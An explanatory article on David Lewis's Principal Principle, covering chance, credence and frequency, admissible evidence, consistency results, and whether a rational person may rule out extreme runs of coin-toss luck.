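# The Principal Principle and the possibility of extreme runs of luck

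## Chance, credence and frequency

The Principal Principle says that a rational person who knows the objective chance of an outcome, and has no information about how it turned out, should be exactly as confident in that outcome as its chance. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will. The name comes from David Lewis's 1980 essay *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* lists the principle, along with a variant Lewis proposed later, among the constraints that philosophers widely expect chance to meet.

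A fair coin has some chance of landing heads twenty, a hundred or even a million times in a row, so anyone who follows the Principal Principle must give each of those runs at least a small degree of belief. Judging whether this is right requires distinguishing several meanings of the word "probability".

### Three statements about one coin

Anna is about to toss a fair coin while Ben watches. Consider three statements:

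- Ben is 50% confident that the coin will land heads.
- Of the coin's 200 tosses so far, 104 landed heads.
- This toss has a 50% chance of landing heads.

The statement about Ben describes a state of mind. Philosophers use the word credence for a person's degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1 and written C. Credence affects how people act. For example, someone with credence 1/2 in heads will pay up to about 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads. If Ben wrongly suspects Anna of cheating, his credence in heads might be 90%, even though the coin is the same.

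The statement about the 200 tosses gives a frequency, the share of actual trials with a certain outcome. Here it is 52%, which anyone with the records can check by counting.

The statement about this toss gives a chance, written P. Lewis used "chance" to mean an objective probability that applies to a single case. It is objective because it does not depend on what anyone believes, and single-case because it does not require any other tosses. If Anna's coin were tossed only once in its existence and landed tails, its frequency of heads would be zero, but the chance of heads on that toss would still have been 50%. Strictly, the chance belongs to the whole arrangement of coin, tosser, air and landing surface. If Anna puts the coin down heads up, the result is the same as a toss that lands heads, but it did not come about by chance.

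Lewis gave a short argument that chance and frequency are different, though they are easy to confuse because both are usually near one half for a fair coin. When many tosses all have the same chance of heads, and that chance is neither 0 nor 1, there is some chance of getting any possible frequency of heads. So there is some chance that the frequency will differ from the chance on each toss, and nothing has a chance of differing from itself. For example, two tosses of a fair coin have a 25% chance of giving two heads and a 25% chance of giving two tails, so there is a 50% chance that the frequency of heads will be 0 or 1 rather than one half.

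A defender of frequencies might instead appeal to the frequency that the coin *would* show if someone tossed it forever. Lewis replied that countless sequences *might* result, with countless frequencies among them, so no single sequence is the one that *would* result.

Some frequentists deny that single events have chances. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that probability applies only where the same event repeats many times or many similar things are involved at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this restriction as a conclusion theorists reached because single-case chance is hard to explain, not as part of the ordinary concept of chance. Its counterexample is a coin with a 2/3 bias towards heads. A reasonable person's credence that the next toss will land heads is 2/3. Symmetry between the two sides cannot explain why that credence is right, but a 2/3 chance of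 heads on that toss can. This seems a good reason to keep single-case chance, though chances might still reduce to frequencies in some less direct way.

Frequencies still matter, because a lopsided record is good evidence of a lopsided chance. One can reasonably doubt whether coin tosses involve real chance at all. Lewis thought they did, but offered doubters a radioactive atom in place of the coin. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, whatever anyone thinks about it. The coin remains the easier example to calculate with.

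### Chances change with time

Lewis used a labyrinth to illustrate how chance changes over time. Suppose you enter at 11:00, planning to toss a coin at every branch, and your chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42%. In the first half hour you stray into a region from which the centre is hard to reach, and by 11:30 the chance has dropped to 26%. By 11:45 lucky tosses have brought you close, and the chance is 78%. You arrive at 11:49, and from then on the chance that you reach the centre by noon is 100%.

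Once Anna's coin has landed, the chance that it landed heads is either 1 or 0. The same holds for any claim about the past, because the past can no longer turn out differently. If Ben has not seen the result, he can still reasonably have a credence of 50% that the coin landed heads.

People often mention a chance without mentioning a time. Someone who remarks the next day that you had a 42% chance of reaching the centre means your chance at 11:00, when you set out. Lewis called the chance at the beginning of the interval in question the "endpoint chance". The time also matters for runs of luck. Before the first of ten fair tosses, the chance that all ten land heads is 1/1,024. If the first nine land heads, the chance of all ten is 1/2 before the last toss.

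Chance also depends on what the world is like. If the passages had been longer or the walker slower, the chance would have been something other than 42%. Lewis therefore treated chance as a function that takes three inputs (a proposition, a time and a world) and returns a number.

### Worlds, propositions and some arithmetic

In this literature, a possible world is a way for things to be, complete in every detail and through all of time. A proposition is what a statement expresses, and Lewis identified it with the set of worlds at which it is true. The proposition that a coin lands heads is thus the set of all worlds where it does. For two tosses, the worlds fall into four groups by result: HH, HT, TH and TT. The proposition that the tosses match consists of the worlds in HH and TT.

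Probabilities of propositions follow rules that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives their elementary form: no probability is negative, the proposition that covers every possibility has probability 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities. If each of the four groups has probability 1/4, the probability that the tosses match is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Lewis took both credence and chance to obey these rules. The rules fix only the extremes, 1 for the proposition that covers every possibility and 0 for one that covers none, so values in between, such as the 1/4 here, have to come from elsewhere.

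Conditional probability is the probability of one proposition given another:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

Given that at least one of two fair tosses lands heads, the probability that both do is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. The condition must have nonzero probability, because division by zero is undefined. This requirement is harmless with two tosses but becomes a real difficulty with infinitely many.

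Two propositions are probabilistically independent when the probability of both together is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Heads on the first toss of a fair coin and heads on the second are independent because the probability of both, 1/4, is the product of their separate probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2. Equivalently, the probability of heads on the second toss is the same whether or not the first landed heads. This is the definition of independence, and a given series of tosses may not meet it. If a soft coin gets a dent each time it lands heads, the chance of heads on a later toss may depend on the earlier results, and multiplying the separate chances may give a wrong answer.

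The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditionalizing as dropping to zero the credence in whatever the new evidence rules out, then scaling up the remaining credences until they add to 1. Suppose Anna tosses a fair coin twice in another room, and Ben gives each of the four results a credence of 1/4. He then learns only that at least one toss landed heads. His credence in TT falls to zero, and his credence in each of the other three results rises to 1/3. His new credence in two heads equals his old credence in two heads *given* at least one, calculated above. Ben had that conditional credence before the news arrived, and he conditionalizes by adopting it as his unconditional credence afterwards. Lewis assumed that this is one reasonable way to learn from experience, and left open whether it is the only one.

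Bayes's theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability. It turns the credence in some evidence given a hypothesis into the credence in the hypothesis given the evidence:

C(H | E) = C(E | H) × C(H) / C(E).

Suppose Ben picks one of two coins at random, knowing that one is fair and the other has heads on both sides. He tosses it once and it lands heads. Before the toss, his credence that he had picked the two-headed coin was 1/2, and his credence in heads was 3/4, the average of 1 and 1/2. His credence that he has the two-headed coin should now be (1 × 1/2) / (3/4), which is 2/3.

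Chance enters the calculation through the likelihood, C(E | H). Ben's likelihoods were 1 and 1/2 because those are the chances of heads with the two coins. If he could choose any likelihoods he liked, he would not have to believe anything in particular about the coin, whatever the record of tosses.

### From Carnap's pair to Lewis's

The idea that "probability" has two legitimate meanings is older than Lewis's essay. Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science, argued for it in 1945. One meaning was degree of confirmation, the extent to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and the other was relative frequency in the long run. Carnap insisted that both concepts were useful and that neither should be faulted for differing from the other.

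Karl Popper then moved the physical concept of probability towards the single case. In articles published in 1957 and 1959, he proposed that probabilities are propensities, or tendencies of an experimental arrangement to produce particular results. According to *Propensity Representations of Probability*, one of his main motives was to interpret the probabilities of single events in quantum mechanics as objective.

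*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* objects to defining a propensity by its effects, so that a propensity of one sixth to land six means that endless repetition would give sixes a sixth of the time. A fair die can produce any sequence of results, so its propensity makes that frequency only probable, not certain. The definition would therefore rely on the notion of probability it was meant to supply.

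The British philosopher D. H. Mellor developed a different version in *The Matter of Chance* (1971). According to Glynn (2011), in *Review of D. H. Mellor, The Matter of Chance*, Mellor compared the bias of a coin to the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass breaks when someone drops it on a hard floor, while a coin's bias shows itself on a flip in the chances of the various results rather than in any one result.

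Mellor also had an argument for why a symmetrical coin has a chance of one half of landing heads. If we chalk a T on the heads side and an H on the tails side, the coin's bias does not change. The tails side, now marked H, has every relevant physical property that the heads side had, so it must have the same chance of landing up. If we ignore the possibility of the coin landing on edge, each side therefore has a chance of one half. The argument does not appeal to our ignorance of what will happen. Glynn accepts the reasoning but doubts that propensities contribute anything to it. On Glynn's view, the argument requires only that the chance depends on the coin's other physical properties.

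Lewis thought Carnap was right to want two concepts of probability but had not chosen quite the right ones. He replaced degree of confirmation with credence, and long-run frequency with single-case chance. He acknowledged a large debt to Mellor, whose view he called very close to his own, though he added, "exactly how close, I am not prepared to say". Glynn reads Mellor as not only accepting single-case chance but also having already defined chance by its role in guiding reasonable belief, a role that the Principal Principle makes exact.

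Replacing confirmation with credence changed the subject from a relation between evidence and hypothesis to a person's opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that Lewis wanted no logical or objective overtones even for the credences a person would have before any evidence. Not everyone regards credence as a straightforward replacement for confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidential support, personal confidence and physical probability as the three main concepts of probability.

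The change from frequency to chance matters for runs of luck. If the probability of heads is just the long-run frequency of heads, then a coin with a probability of one half that lands heads forever is a contradiction in terms. Once chance is a property of each individual toss, there is no contradiction, and whether a fair coin could land heads forever becomes a serious question.

### The question about runs

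The chance that a fair coin lands heads on twenty independent tosses is 1 in 1,048,576. This chance is small but positive, so the run can happen. A person who is certain of the chance should have the same credence that the run will occur.

Anyone who watched a coin land heads a hundred times in a row would conclude that something was wrong with the coin, but that is a conclusion about its chance of landing heads. By Bayes's theorem, Ben can become almost certain that the coin in front of him is not fair and still allow that a fair coin could have landed the same way. The open question is whether a person whose beliefs should match the chances she knows must always allow for such a run, or may sometimes exclude it altogether.

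The arithmetic suggests that a finite run of heads in independent tosses cannot be ruled out, however long it is. The question is harder when one of the assumptions behind that arithmetic fails. An infinite run of heads has a chance that is either zero or infinitesimal. On some theories, the outcomes of all the tosses, including future ones, determine the chance of heads, so a long enough run would mean that the coin had never been fair. Some philosophers have also recently proposed laws of nature under which certain sequences could not occur.

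## What the Principal Principle says

Lewis introduced the principle with four questions about a coin. He answered them without argument, hoping readers would find the answers obviously right and accept them as evidence for a general rule.

### Four questions about a coin

Someone will toss a coin at noon today. You are sure that it has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else that bears on the result. Lewis held that you should then be 50% confident that it will land heads.

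Suppose you also have evidence that seems to favour heads. The coin's weight is off-centre, 86 of its 100 earlier tosses landed heads, and duplicates of it have landed heads in about 90% of thousands of tosses. You are still sure that the chance of heads at noon is 50%. Your confidence in heads should then remain 50%, because this evidence is relevant to the noon toss only as evidence about the chance, and you are already sure of the chance. Lewis called this kind of uncertainty resilient, because new evidence does not remove it.

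Lewis granted that perhaps nobody could reasonably stay sure that such a coin is fair. He said this does not matter, because there can still be a right credence in heads for someone who unreasonably does. Similarly, a moral code that forbids robbery can still require those who rob anyway to rob only the rich.

In the third question it is afternoon, and you have evidence about the result of the toss. You may know that the coin landed heads, or a fairly reliable witness may have told you so, or the witness may have told you that nine out of ten tosses landed heads and the noon toss was one of the ten. You are as sure as ever that the chance of heads just before noon was 50%, but your credence in heads should now be not far short of 100%. This evidence bears on the result directly, not just through the chance. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible, unlike the record of earlier tosses, which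 is admissible.

The last question drops the assumption that you are sure of the chance. You have no news of the result, and you divide your belief among three hypotheses:

| Chance of heads | Your credence in this hypothesis | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 13.5% |
| 35% | 22% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 51% | 40.8% |

Your credence in heads should be 62%, the sum of the products. If you were sure of any one hypothesis, you would adopt its chance of heads as your credence, so you should weight each chance by your credence in that hypothesis. 62% is the right credence even though you are certain that the chance of heads is not 62%, since the chance is different from 62% under all three hypotheses.

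### The rule behind the answers

Lewis put the rule in one line:

C(A | XE) = x

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is any proposition that has a chance, such as that the coin lands heads at noon.
- x is a number from 0 to 1.
- X is the proposition that the chance of A, at some time t, is x.
- E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at time t.
- C is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the degrees of belief that a reasonable person would have before getting any evidence.

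No one has ever been in the position that C describes. C separates how a person judges evidence from the evidence she has. Her credences today come from conditionalizing C on everything she has learned. Lewis did not try to analyse what makes an initial credence function reasonable. He required only that someone who started with it and conditionalized would end up with reasonable beliefs whatever she experienced, and that it be regular, assigning credence zero only to the impossible proposition.

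C cannot stand for a person's current credences. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, shows that this reading leads to a contradiction, and points out that Lewis adopted it in a later paper. Suppose Ben has watched a fair coin land heads. His current credence in heads is 1, and it remains 1 given that the chance was 50%, but the altered rule requires that conditional credence to be 1/2. Requiring E to be admissible does not help, because the contradiction comes from what Ben already knows, not from anything added as E. In the original rule, what Ben saw has to go into E, where it is inadmissible, so the rule does not apply.

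Without E, the rule is that if you know only that the chance of A is x, your credence in A should be x. Vranas (2004), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, calls this the Minimal Principle and illustrates it with a defective crystal ball that shows the chances of future events instead of the events themselves. If the ball shows an 80% chance that the stock market will crash next week, you should be 80% confident of a crash. Suppose the ball then malfunctions and also displays the chances of other events, past and future. Under the full principle, you should ignore the extra output as long as it is admissible. Lewis had no definition of admissibility, but he saw that the strength of the principle depends on it. The principle would never apply if nothing were admissible, and it would be inconsistent if everything were.

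The answer to the last of the four questions follows from the rule and ordinary probability theory. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the competing hypotheses about the chance of A, with values x₁, x₂ and so on, then

C(A | E) = C(X₁ | E) × x₁ + C(X₂ | E) × x₂ + …

### Why x has to be a number

The letter x stands for a number such as 0.5. Lewis warned against replacing it with a description of a number, even a correct one. If we replace x with "the chance of A", X becomes the proposition that the chance of A equals the chance of A, which is trivially true and can be ignored. The principle would then require your credence in A to equal the chance of A, whatever you know. If the coin is in fact fair, you would have to be 50% confident of heads even if all your evidence indicated a heavy bias.

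In 1966, David Miller published a paradox that used a similar substitution against an earlier rule, under which the probability of A, given that the probability of A is r, is r. If a coin has an 80% chance of heads and a 20% chance of tails, and "the chance of tails" replaces r, the rule implies that, given that the chance of heads equals the chance of tails, the probability of heads is the chance of tails, which is 0.2. But the two chances can be equal only if both are 0.5, so the rule also implies that this probability is 0.5, contradicting the first result. Philosophers including Popper, J. L. Mackie and Richard Jeffrey wrote about the paradox, and Vranas still advises care in applying the Minimal Principle because of it.

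Lewis's explanation of the error in his own case also applies to Miller's. The numeral "0.2" refers to the same number whatever the world is like, but "the chance of tails" refers to 0.2 in a world where the coin has this bias and to 0.5 in a world where it is fair. The two chances are equal only in worlds where the coin is fair, and there the phrase refers to 0.5. When we give the answer as 0.2, we are using the phrase's value in the actual world. The contradiction comes from treating the two values as one number. Lewis compared this to an argument about the planets, of which astronomers then counted nine. How things happen to be can affect whether the number of planets is nine, but not whether a given number is nine. As Meacham notes, reading x as a variable that ranges over numbers avoids the paradox.

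The principle does not require people's credences to match chances they don't know. When Ben picked at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one, his credence of 3/4 in heads followed the principle, even though the chance had to be either 1/2 or 1. Similarly, someone with good reason to think a biased coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads.

### Conditioning on the whole past

The principle as stated concerns one chance at a time. Lewis derived a second version that gives all the chances at a time together:

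P(A) = C(A | HT)

P(A) is the chance of A at a particular time in a particular world. H is the complete history of that world up to that time. T is the complete theory of chance for that world, a set of conditionals of the form "if history up to this time were such and such, the chance of A would be x".

To illustrate the derivation, suppose a soft coin starts out fair, but landing heads on the first toss dents it and raises the chance of heads on the second toss to 60%. The first toss has landed heads, and A is the proposition that the second will too.

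1. Let x be the chance of A at this time and world, here 0.6. X is the proposition that the chance is x, so X is true at this world.
2. H is admissible because it concerns only the past. T is admissible because it specifies how chances depend on history without revealing how later chance events turn out. Lewis took any combination of admissible propositions to be admissible, so HT is too.
3. H, T and X are all true at this world, so they are compatible. The principle applies with HT as the evidence E, which gives C(A | XHT) = x.
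4. HT already implies X. T includes the conditional that if history has gone as H describes, the chance of A is 0.6, and H confirms that it has gone that way. Adding X to HT therefore adds no information, and C(A | HT) = x.
5. Since x is the chance of A at this world, P(A) = C(A | HT).

The last step is legitimate because P is the chance function of one specified world, so P(A) refers to the same number throughout. This distinguishes the step from the substitution that Lewis had just forbidden, which it may resemble.

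According to this version, if two people start with different but reasonable credences, and each learns the whole past and how chance works but nothing more, both will end up with credences equal to the chances. Lewis illustrated this by dividing the space of possible worlds into tiny squares, so that worlds in the same square share their history to date and their theory of chance. He coloured a world black if A is true there and white if it is not, then blurred the picture until each square was an even grey. The darkness of a square is the chance of A at every world in it, although each world is either black or white.

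The original principle may be slightly stronger than this version. Any admissible evidence of the kinds Lewis considered, combined with the proposition that the chance of A is x, covers a set of whole squares with the same shade. If there are finitely many squares, the credence in A across the set is an average of equal numbers, so it must be x. This reasoning can fail if there are infinitely many squares, but Lewis thought the failures too peculiar to matter, and Meacham agrees.

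No one knows the whole history of the world, but Meacham shows that the second version still constrains people who know much less. Suppose your evidence leaves open only two combinations of history and theory, and A has a chance of 1/2 on one and 1/3 on the other. Your credence in A must then be the average of these chances, weighted by your credence in each combination. If you find the two equally credible, it must be 5/12. This is the same method as in the fourth question, with complete histories and theories as the hypotheses.

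### Two consequences for chance

The principle connects chance with credence, but some of what follows from it concerns chance alone.

The principle implies that chances obey the axioms of probability. For example, if a coin must land either heads or tails, it cannot have a 50% chance of heads and a 60% chance of tails. Credences obey the axioms, and so do credences conditional on HT, because conditionalizing a probability function always gives another probability function. By the second version of the principle, these conditional credences are the chances. Lewis concluded that we do not need to assume separately that chance is a kind of probability.

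This argument assumes that credences obey the axioms. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2017), in *The Double Life of Probability*, argues for the same conclusion from predictive accuracy. If a set of chances violates the axioms, some set that obeys them is closer to the truth however things turn out. Suppose we count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and measure distance from the truth by adding up the squared errors. Chances of 0.5 for heads and 0.6 for tails score 0.61 if the coin lands heads and 0.41 if it lands tails. Chances of 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1, score 0.605 and 0.405, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz concludes that numbers violating the axioms could not serve as an expert for our beliefs to follow. This argument does not assume that credences obey the axioms, but it does assume a way of measuring accuracy and that an expert should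 not be needlessly inaccurate.

The other consequence is that past events no longer have intermediate chances. Suppose A is a true proposition about the past, for example that yesterday's toss landed heads. As a matter of history, A is itself admissible now, so it can take the place of E:

C(A | XA) = x

But the probability of A given A and anything compatible with it is 1, so x, the present chance of A, must be 1. If yesterday's toss landed tails instead, the same argument gives tails a chance of 1 and heads a chance of 0. Lewis pictured time as a tree whose single trunk is the one past that still has any chance of being actual, and whose many branches are the possible futures. The derivation assumes that information about the past is always admissible, which Lewis thought might fail in worlds with time travellers or people who can foresee the results of chance events.

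Lewis also believed that chance is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws fix everything that happens. Meacham classes this belief as an assumption independent of the Principal Principle.

### Whether anyone could satisfy the principle

A norm of rationality is of little use if no possible set of beliefs satisfies it. According to *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited* (Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro, 2025), philosophers discussed the Principal Principle for decades without checking whether any set of beliefs could satisfy it, and Lewis seems never to have published an example of credences that do.

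Rédei and Gyenis (2013), in *Can Bayesian agents always be rational?*, raised the problem in a general form. They asked whether someone who has credences about ordinary events, but none yet about chances, can always add credences about chances as the principle requires without changing the ones she has. Bana (2016), in *On the Formal Consistency of the Principal Principle*, showed that she can in most cases, but also argued that the principle does not have to pass this test. In *Measure theoretic analysis of consistency of the Principal Principle* (2016), Rédei and Gyenis proved that an abstract form of the principle is consistent. They also proved that a stricter form, which adds a stability requirement, is consistent in a weak sense, and left open whether it is consistent in a stronger one.

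Wroński and colleagues give a small example that satisfies the basic rule, C(A | X) = x. Someone gives credences of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 to three possible worlds, a, b and c. Worlds a and b have the same chances: 1/3 for a, 2/3 for b and 0 for c. At world c, the chance of c is 1. The proposition that a has a chance of 1/3 is therefore true only at a and b. Given that proposition, the credence in a is 1/7 divided by 3/7, which is 1/3, as required. The other propositions about chance work out in the same way.

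In 2017, Hawthorne, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson argued that the principle implies a version of the Principle of Indifference, under which certain propositions must have a credence of exactly 1/2. In the example, no combination of the three worlds has a credence of 1/2, so Wroński and colleagues conclude that the implication fails. They acknowledge that its defenders could avoid the counterexample by accepting a further condition, which they consider arbitrary.

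These chances were chosen to suit the credences. Wroński and colleagues show that someone can keep the same credences and consider other chances if she divides each world into finer possibilities. For example, one hypothesis might give each world a chance of 1/3, and another might give the worlds chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For the first hypothesis, she sets aside a credence of 1/21 from each world, so her credence in each world given that hypothesis is 1/3. For the second, she sets aside 1/21, 2/21 and 1/21, which are in the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The two hypotheses together use a third of her credence and leave the rest for other hypotheses.

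The method works only if there is enough credence to set aside. Wroński and colleagues prove that, for a countable set of chance functions and credences built up from individual possibilities, it works if and only if each chance function can be multiplied by some positive constant so that it gives every proposition a smaller number than the person's credence does. Where the credence is zero, the chance must be zero too. With finitely many possibilities, this means that the person may not give zero credence to anything that has a positive chance on one of the hypotheses.

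By this result, if you are 10% confident that a coin is fair, your credence in ten heads in a row must be at least a tenth of the fair coin's 1/1,024 chance, or 1 in 10,240, whatever you think an unfair coin would do. Under the principle, you can give the run zero credence only if you also give zero credence to the coin's being fair.

The theorem also resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. A chance function is called immodest if it gives a chance of 1 to being the correct chance function, and modest otherwise. Lewis and others held that only immodest chances could guide credence in the way the principle requires, while some mathematical results seemed to allow any chances. Wroński and colleagues explain that the restriction holds when the chance functions also assign chances to propositions about which chance function is correct. Lewis eventually adopted an amended rule, the New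 Principle, for this case. If the chance functions assign chances only to ordinary events, modest chances can guide credence too.

The principle is harder to satisfy once it includes admissible evidence E, because E must leave the credence in A unchanged. Suppose you roll a fair five-sided die and A is the proposition that it lands on 4 or 5, which has a chance of 2/5. Evidence about the roll leaves the credence in A at 2/5 only if exactly two fifths of the faces still possible are a 4 or a 5. That is impossible with fewer than five faces, so only trivial evidence, which rules out no faces, qualifies. On a six-sided die, by contrast, A has a chance of 1/3, and learning that the result is odd leaves the credence in A at 1/3. Wroński and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arises whenever a proposition about chance is true at a prime number of worlds that a person finds equally credible.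 They also prove that, as the number of equally credible worlds grows, the probability that two randomly chosen propositions are independent approaches zero.

The difficulty with prime numbers depends on there being finitely many worlds, all equally credible, and few people's beliefs fit that description. Still, Wroński and colleagues prefer to drop E from the principle, at least until someone works out the details for infinite cases. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, goes further and argues that the principle is hard to reconcile with the standard view of credences as probabilities. Without E, however, the principle covers only someone who knows the chance of heads and nothing else, and it no longer determines what to believe about a coin that has landed heads 86 times in 100.

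## Which evidence the principle lets you set aside

A record of a coin's earlier tosses is admissible evidence about the noon toss, but a witness's report of the result is not. Lewis never defined admissibility exactly, and philosophers still disagree about which evidence is admissible.

### Why some evidence must count and some must not

If no evidence were admissible, the principle would be empty, because nobody knows only the chance of an outcome.

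If all evidence were admissible, E could be the proposition that the coin landed heads. Given that proposition, the rules of probability require a credence of 1 in heads. But the principle would require a credence of 1/2, because the chance of heads was 1/2, and no one could satisfy both requirements.

The same reasoning shows that evidence cannot simply be admissible or inadmissible at a time. As Wroński and colleagues point out, if a proposition with a chance below 1 were admissible for every purpose, it would be admissible as evidence for itself, and the contradiction would return. Masterton reports in *Understanding Admissibility* (2013) that Michael Thau proposed in 1994 that a proposition is admissible only relative to another proposition, and that Lewis agreed. For example, the result of one toss is inadmissible for that toss but can be admissible for a later one. Lewis also came to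 accept that admissibility comes in degrees, so evidence that reveals very little about the future might be nearly admissible.

### Lewis's two admissible kinds

Lewis thought that information about history up to the present is admissible "as a rule". Just before a toss, this includes the results of all earlier tosses, the exact structure of the coin and everything nearby that might affect the toss. Once you know the chance of an outcome, these facts should not change how confident you are in it. Lewis compared this to a criminal case in which everyone already accepts that the suspect fired the gun, so fingerprints on the trigger do not strengthen the case.

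If you are still sure that a coin is fair after 99 heads in a row, the run is admissible evidence about the next toss, so your credence in heads on that toss should remain 1/2.

A statement's tense doesn't reliably show whether it is about the past. "Fred was mortally wounded at 11:58" is in the past tense, but at 11:59 it is partly about the future, because a wound is mortal only if the victim later dies of it. Lewis therefore used possible worlds to define when a proposition is entirely about the past. A proposition is entirely about history up to noon if, whenever two worlds match perfectly up to noon, it is true in both or false in both.

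The other kind of admissible evidence is conditionals about how chance depends on history, such as "if the coin were dented in this way, the chance of heads would be 60%". Lewis asked readers to reconsider the questions about the noon toss after adding any number of such opinions. It seemed to him that the right answers stayed the same.

Lewis had to exclude some conditionals. A "material" conditional is true whenever its if-clause is false. Suppose you learn the material conditional that if history follows a certain course until 11:30, some impossible event will probably happen this year. Since no such event will happen, you have in effect learned that history will take some other course. He therefore required a stronger kind of conditional, with an if-clause that describes all of history up to the time of the chance.

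Lewis admitted combinations of the two kinds because he thought propositions about other subjects, however combined, could not reveal how chance processes turn out. But he worried that on a Humean account of chance, a theory of chance might itself reveal something about the future.

### Evidence that reveals the future

The witness in the earlier example tells you that nine out of ten tosses landed heads and that the noon toss was one of the ten. If the witness is perfectly reliable and the tosses were fair and independent, your credence that the noon toss landed heads should be 90%, because each of the ten tosses is equally likely to be the one that landed tails. The report is therefore inadmissible, even though it leaves open how the noon toss landed. If all ten tosses had taken place before noon, the report that nine landed heads would have been admissible history, and your credence in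 heads at noon would have remained 50%.

News about future chances can also be inadmissible. In Lewis's labyrinth, your chance of reaching the centre is 42% at 11:00. If you learn at 11:00 that your chance will be 26% at 11:30, you learn that you will have bad luck before then, and your credence should fall to 26%. But you may already know at 11:00 that your chance would be 26% at 11:30 *if* you reached a certain point by then. This conditional is admissible because it does not reveal whether you will reach that point.

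Crystal balls are harder, because what the ball shows is already part of the past when you consult it. Suppose it shows heads for a toss that has a 50% chance of heads. Many philosophers have thought that the principle needs an admissibility clause to stop it from requiring a credence of 50% here. Meacham, following Ned Hall, argues that no such clause is needed. If the ball is infallible, the past, which includes the ball's display, guarantees heads. The chance of heads is therefore 100%, and the case as described is impossible. If you merely believe that the ball is infallible, while knowing that the chance of heads is still 50%, your belief is irrational, as the principle implies.

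The same reasoning applies to a ball that is only fairly reliable. Suppose it has correctly predicted 900 of 1,000 tosses. This record is good evidence that after the ball shows heads, the chance of heads is about 90%. But if you are certain that the chance is still 50%, you should regard the ball's successes as luck.

Lewis was more cautious, and allowed that the reports of seers and time travellers might be inadmissible. Suppose a time traveller arrived yesterday and announced that tomorrow's toss will land heads. Her announcement is a fact about yesterday, but her having seen the toss land heads is also a fact about tomorrow, just as describing a wound as mortal implies a later death. For a genuine time traveller, though, the toss is also part of her own past, so the line between history and news of the future is unclear. Lewis set such cases aside and treated all historical information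 as admissible.

### Whether the definition is circular

Lewis described admissible evidence as evidence that affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about the outcome's chance. This can look circular. If admissible evidence is just whatever leaves your credence equal to the chance, the principle requires only that your credence equal the chance when your evidence leaves it equal to the chance. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015) raise this objection in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference* against any account on which admissibility depends on a person's own initial credences.

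Masterton tries to make Lewis's description precise, but the problem is hard to avoid. On one version, E is admissible for A if learning E would not change any reasonable person's credence in A once she knew the chance of A, whatever that chance was. We can't apply this definition without already knowing which initial credences are reasonable, so Masterton concludes that it clarifies what "admissible" means but is mostly useless for finding out what is admissible. Another version considers only one person's credences, which makes it easier to apply but far too subjective. If someone is convinced that her coins always land heads on Tuesdays, then for her the fact that it is Tuesday is inadmissible.

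Hall, who wrote *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), offered a different approach, which treats chance as an expert. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster who gives a 30% probability of rain, and you then see dark clouds that she has not seen. You can still defer to her by asking what probability she would give if she knew about the clouds. Similarly, someone with extra evidence can defer to the chance of the outcome *given* that evidence:

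C(A | E and the chances are given by ch) = ch(A | E)

Here ch is a complete set of chances, and the rule applies only when E has a positive chance. Richard Pettigrew names this rule after the philosopher Isaac Levi in his blog post *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*.

The rule needs no admissibility clause, because it gives the right answers for inadmissible evidence too. Before the ten tosses, the chance of heads at noon given nine heads in all was 90%, so your credence in heads at noon should be 90% when you hear the witness's report. If you learn that the coin landed heads, your credence should be the chance of heads given heads, which is 1. If you learn that twenty fair tosses included at least one tail, your credence in twenty heads should be zero, because the chance of twenty heads given a tail is zero. You can rule out the run only because you have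 learned something about how the tosses turned out.

Hall's definition of admissibility, as Masterton reports it, uses probabilistic independence. E is admissible for A if you are certain that the chances make A and E independent. Masterton agrees that the principle holds whenever this condition is met, but doubts that it captures what Lewis meant, since it does not mention how E provides information about A. Masterton also tries extending the definition to degrees of admissibility, which Hall did not do. An infallible seer's prediction of heads then counts as three times as admissible as the seer's prediction of a five on a die, though both are inadmissible for the same reason. This seems to be a problem for the extension more than for Hall's definition. The difficulty that Wroński and colleagues found with a prime number of equally credible worlds affects any account that requires independence.

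We rarely know the chance of an outcome given everything we have learned. Pettigrew replies in his post that we do not need to know it. We can average the possible values of this conditional chance, weighting each by our credence in it, just as we do when we are unsure whether a coin is fair.

Meacham instead uses Lewis's second version of the principle, C(A | HT) = P(A), which has no admissibility clause. The first version would be too weak without one. Suppose only two combinations of history and theory give A a chance of 1/2, and you find them equally credible. If your credence in A is 0 given one and 1 given the other, the average is 1/2, so you satisfy C(A | X) = x, the first version without the clause. But if you then learn which combination is true, your credence in A will become 0 or 1 when it should be 1/2. The second version excludes such credences because it applies to each combination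 separately.

Meacham then defines admissibility so that the two versions agree. In Lewis's picture of tiny squares, E is admissible if E and X together cover a set of whole squares. The definition is not circular, because it does not mention anyone's credences. It also assumes that the history up to a given time is well defined, so it may fail in worlds where time loops back on itself.

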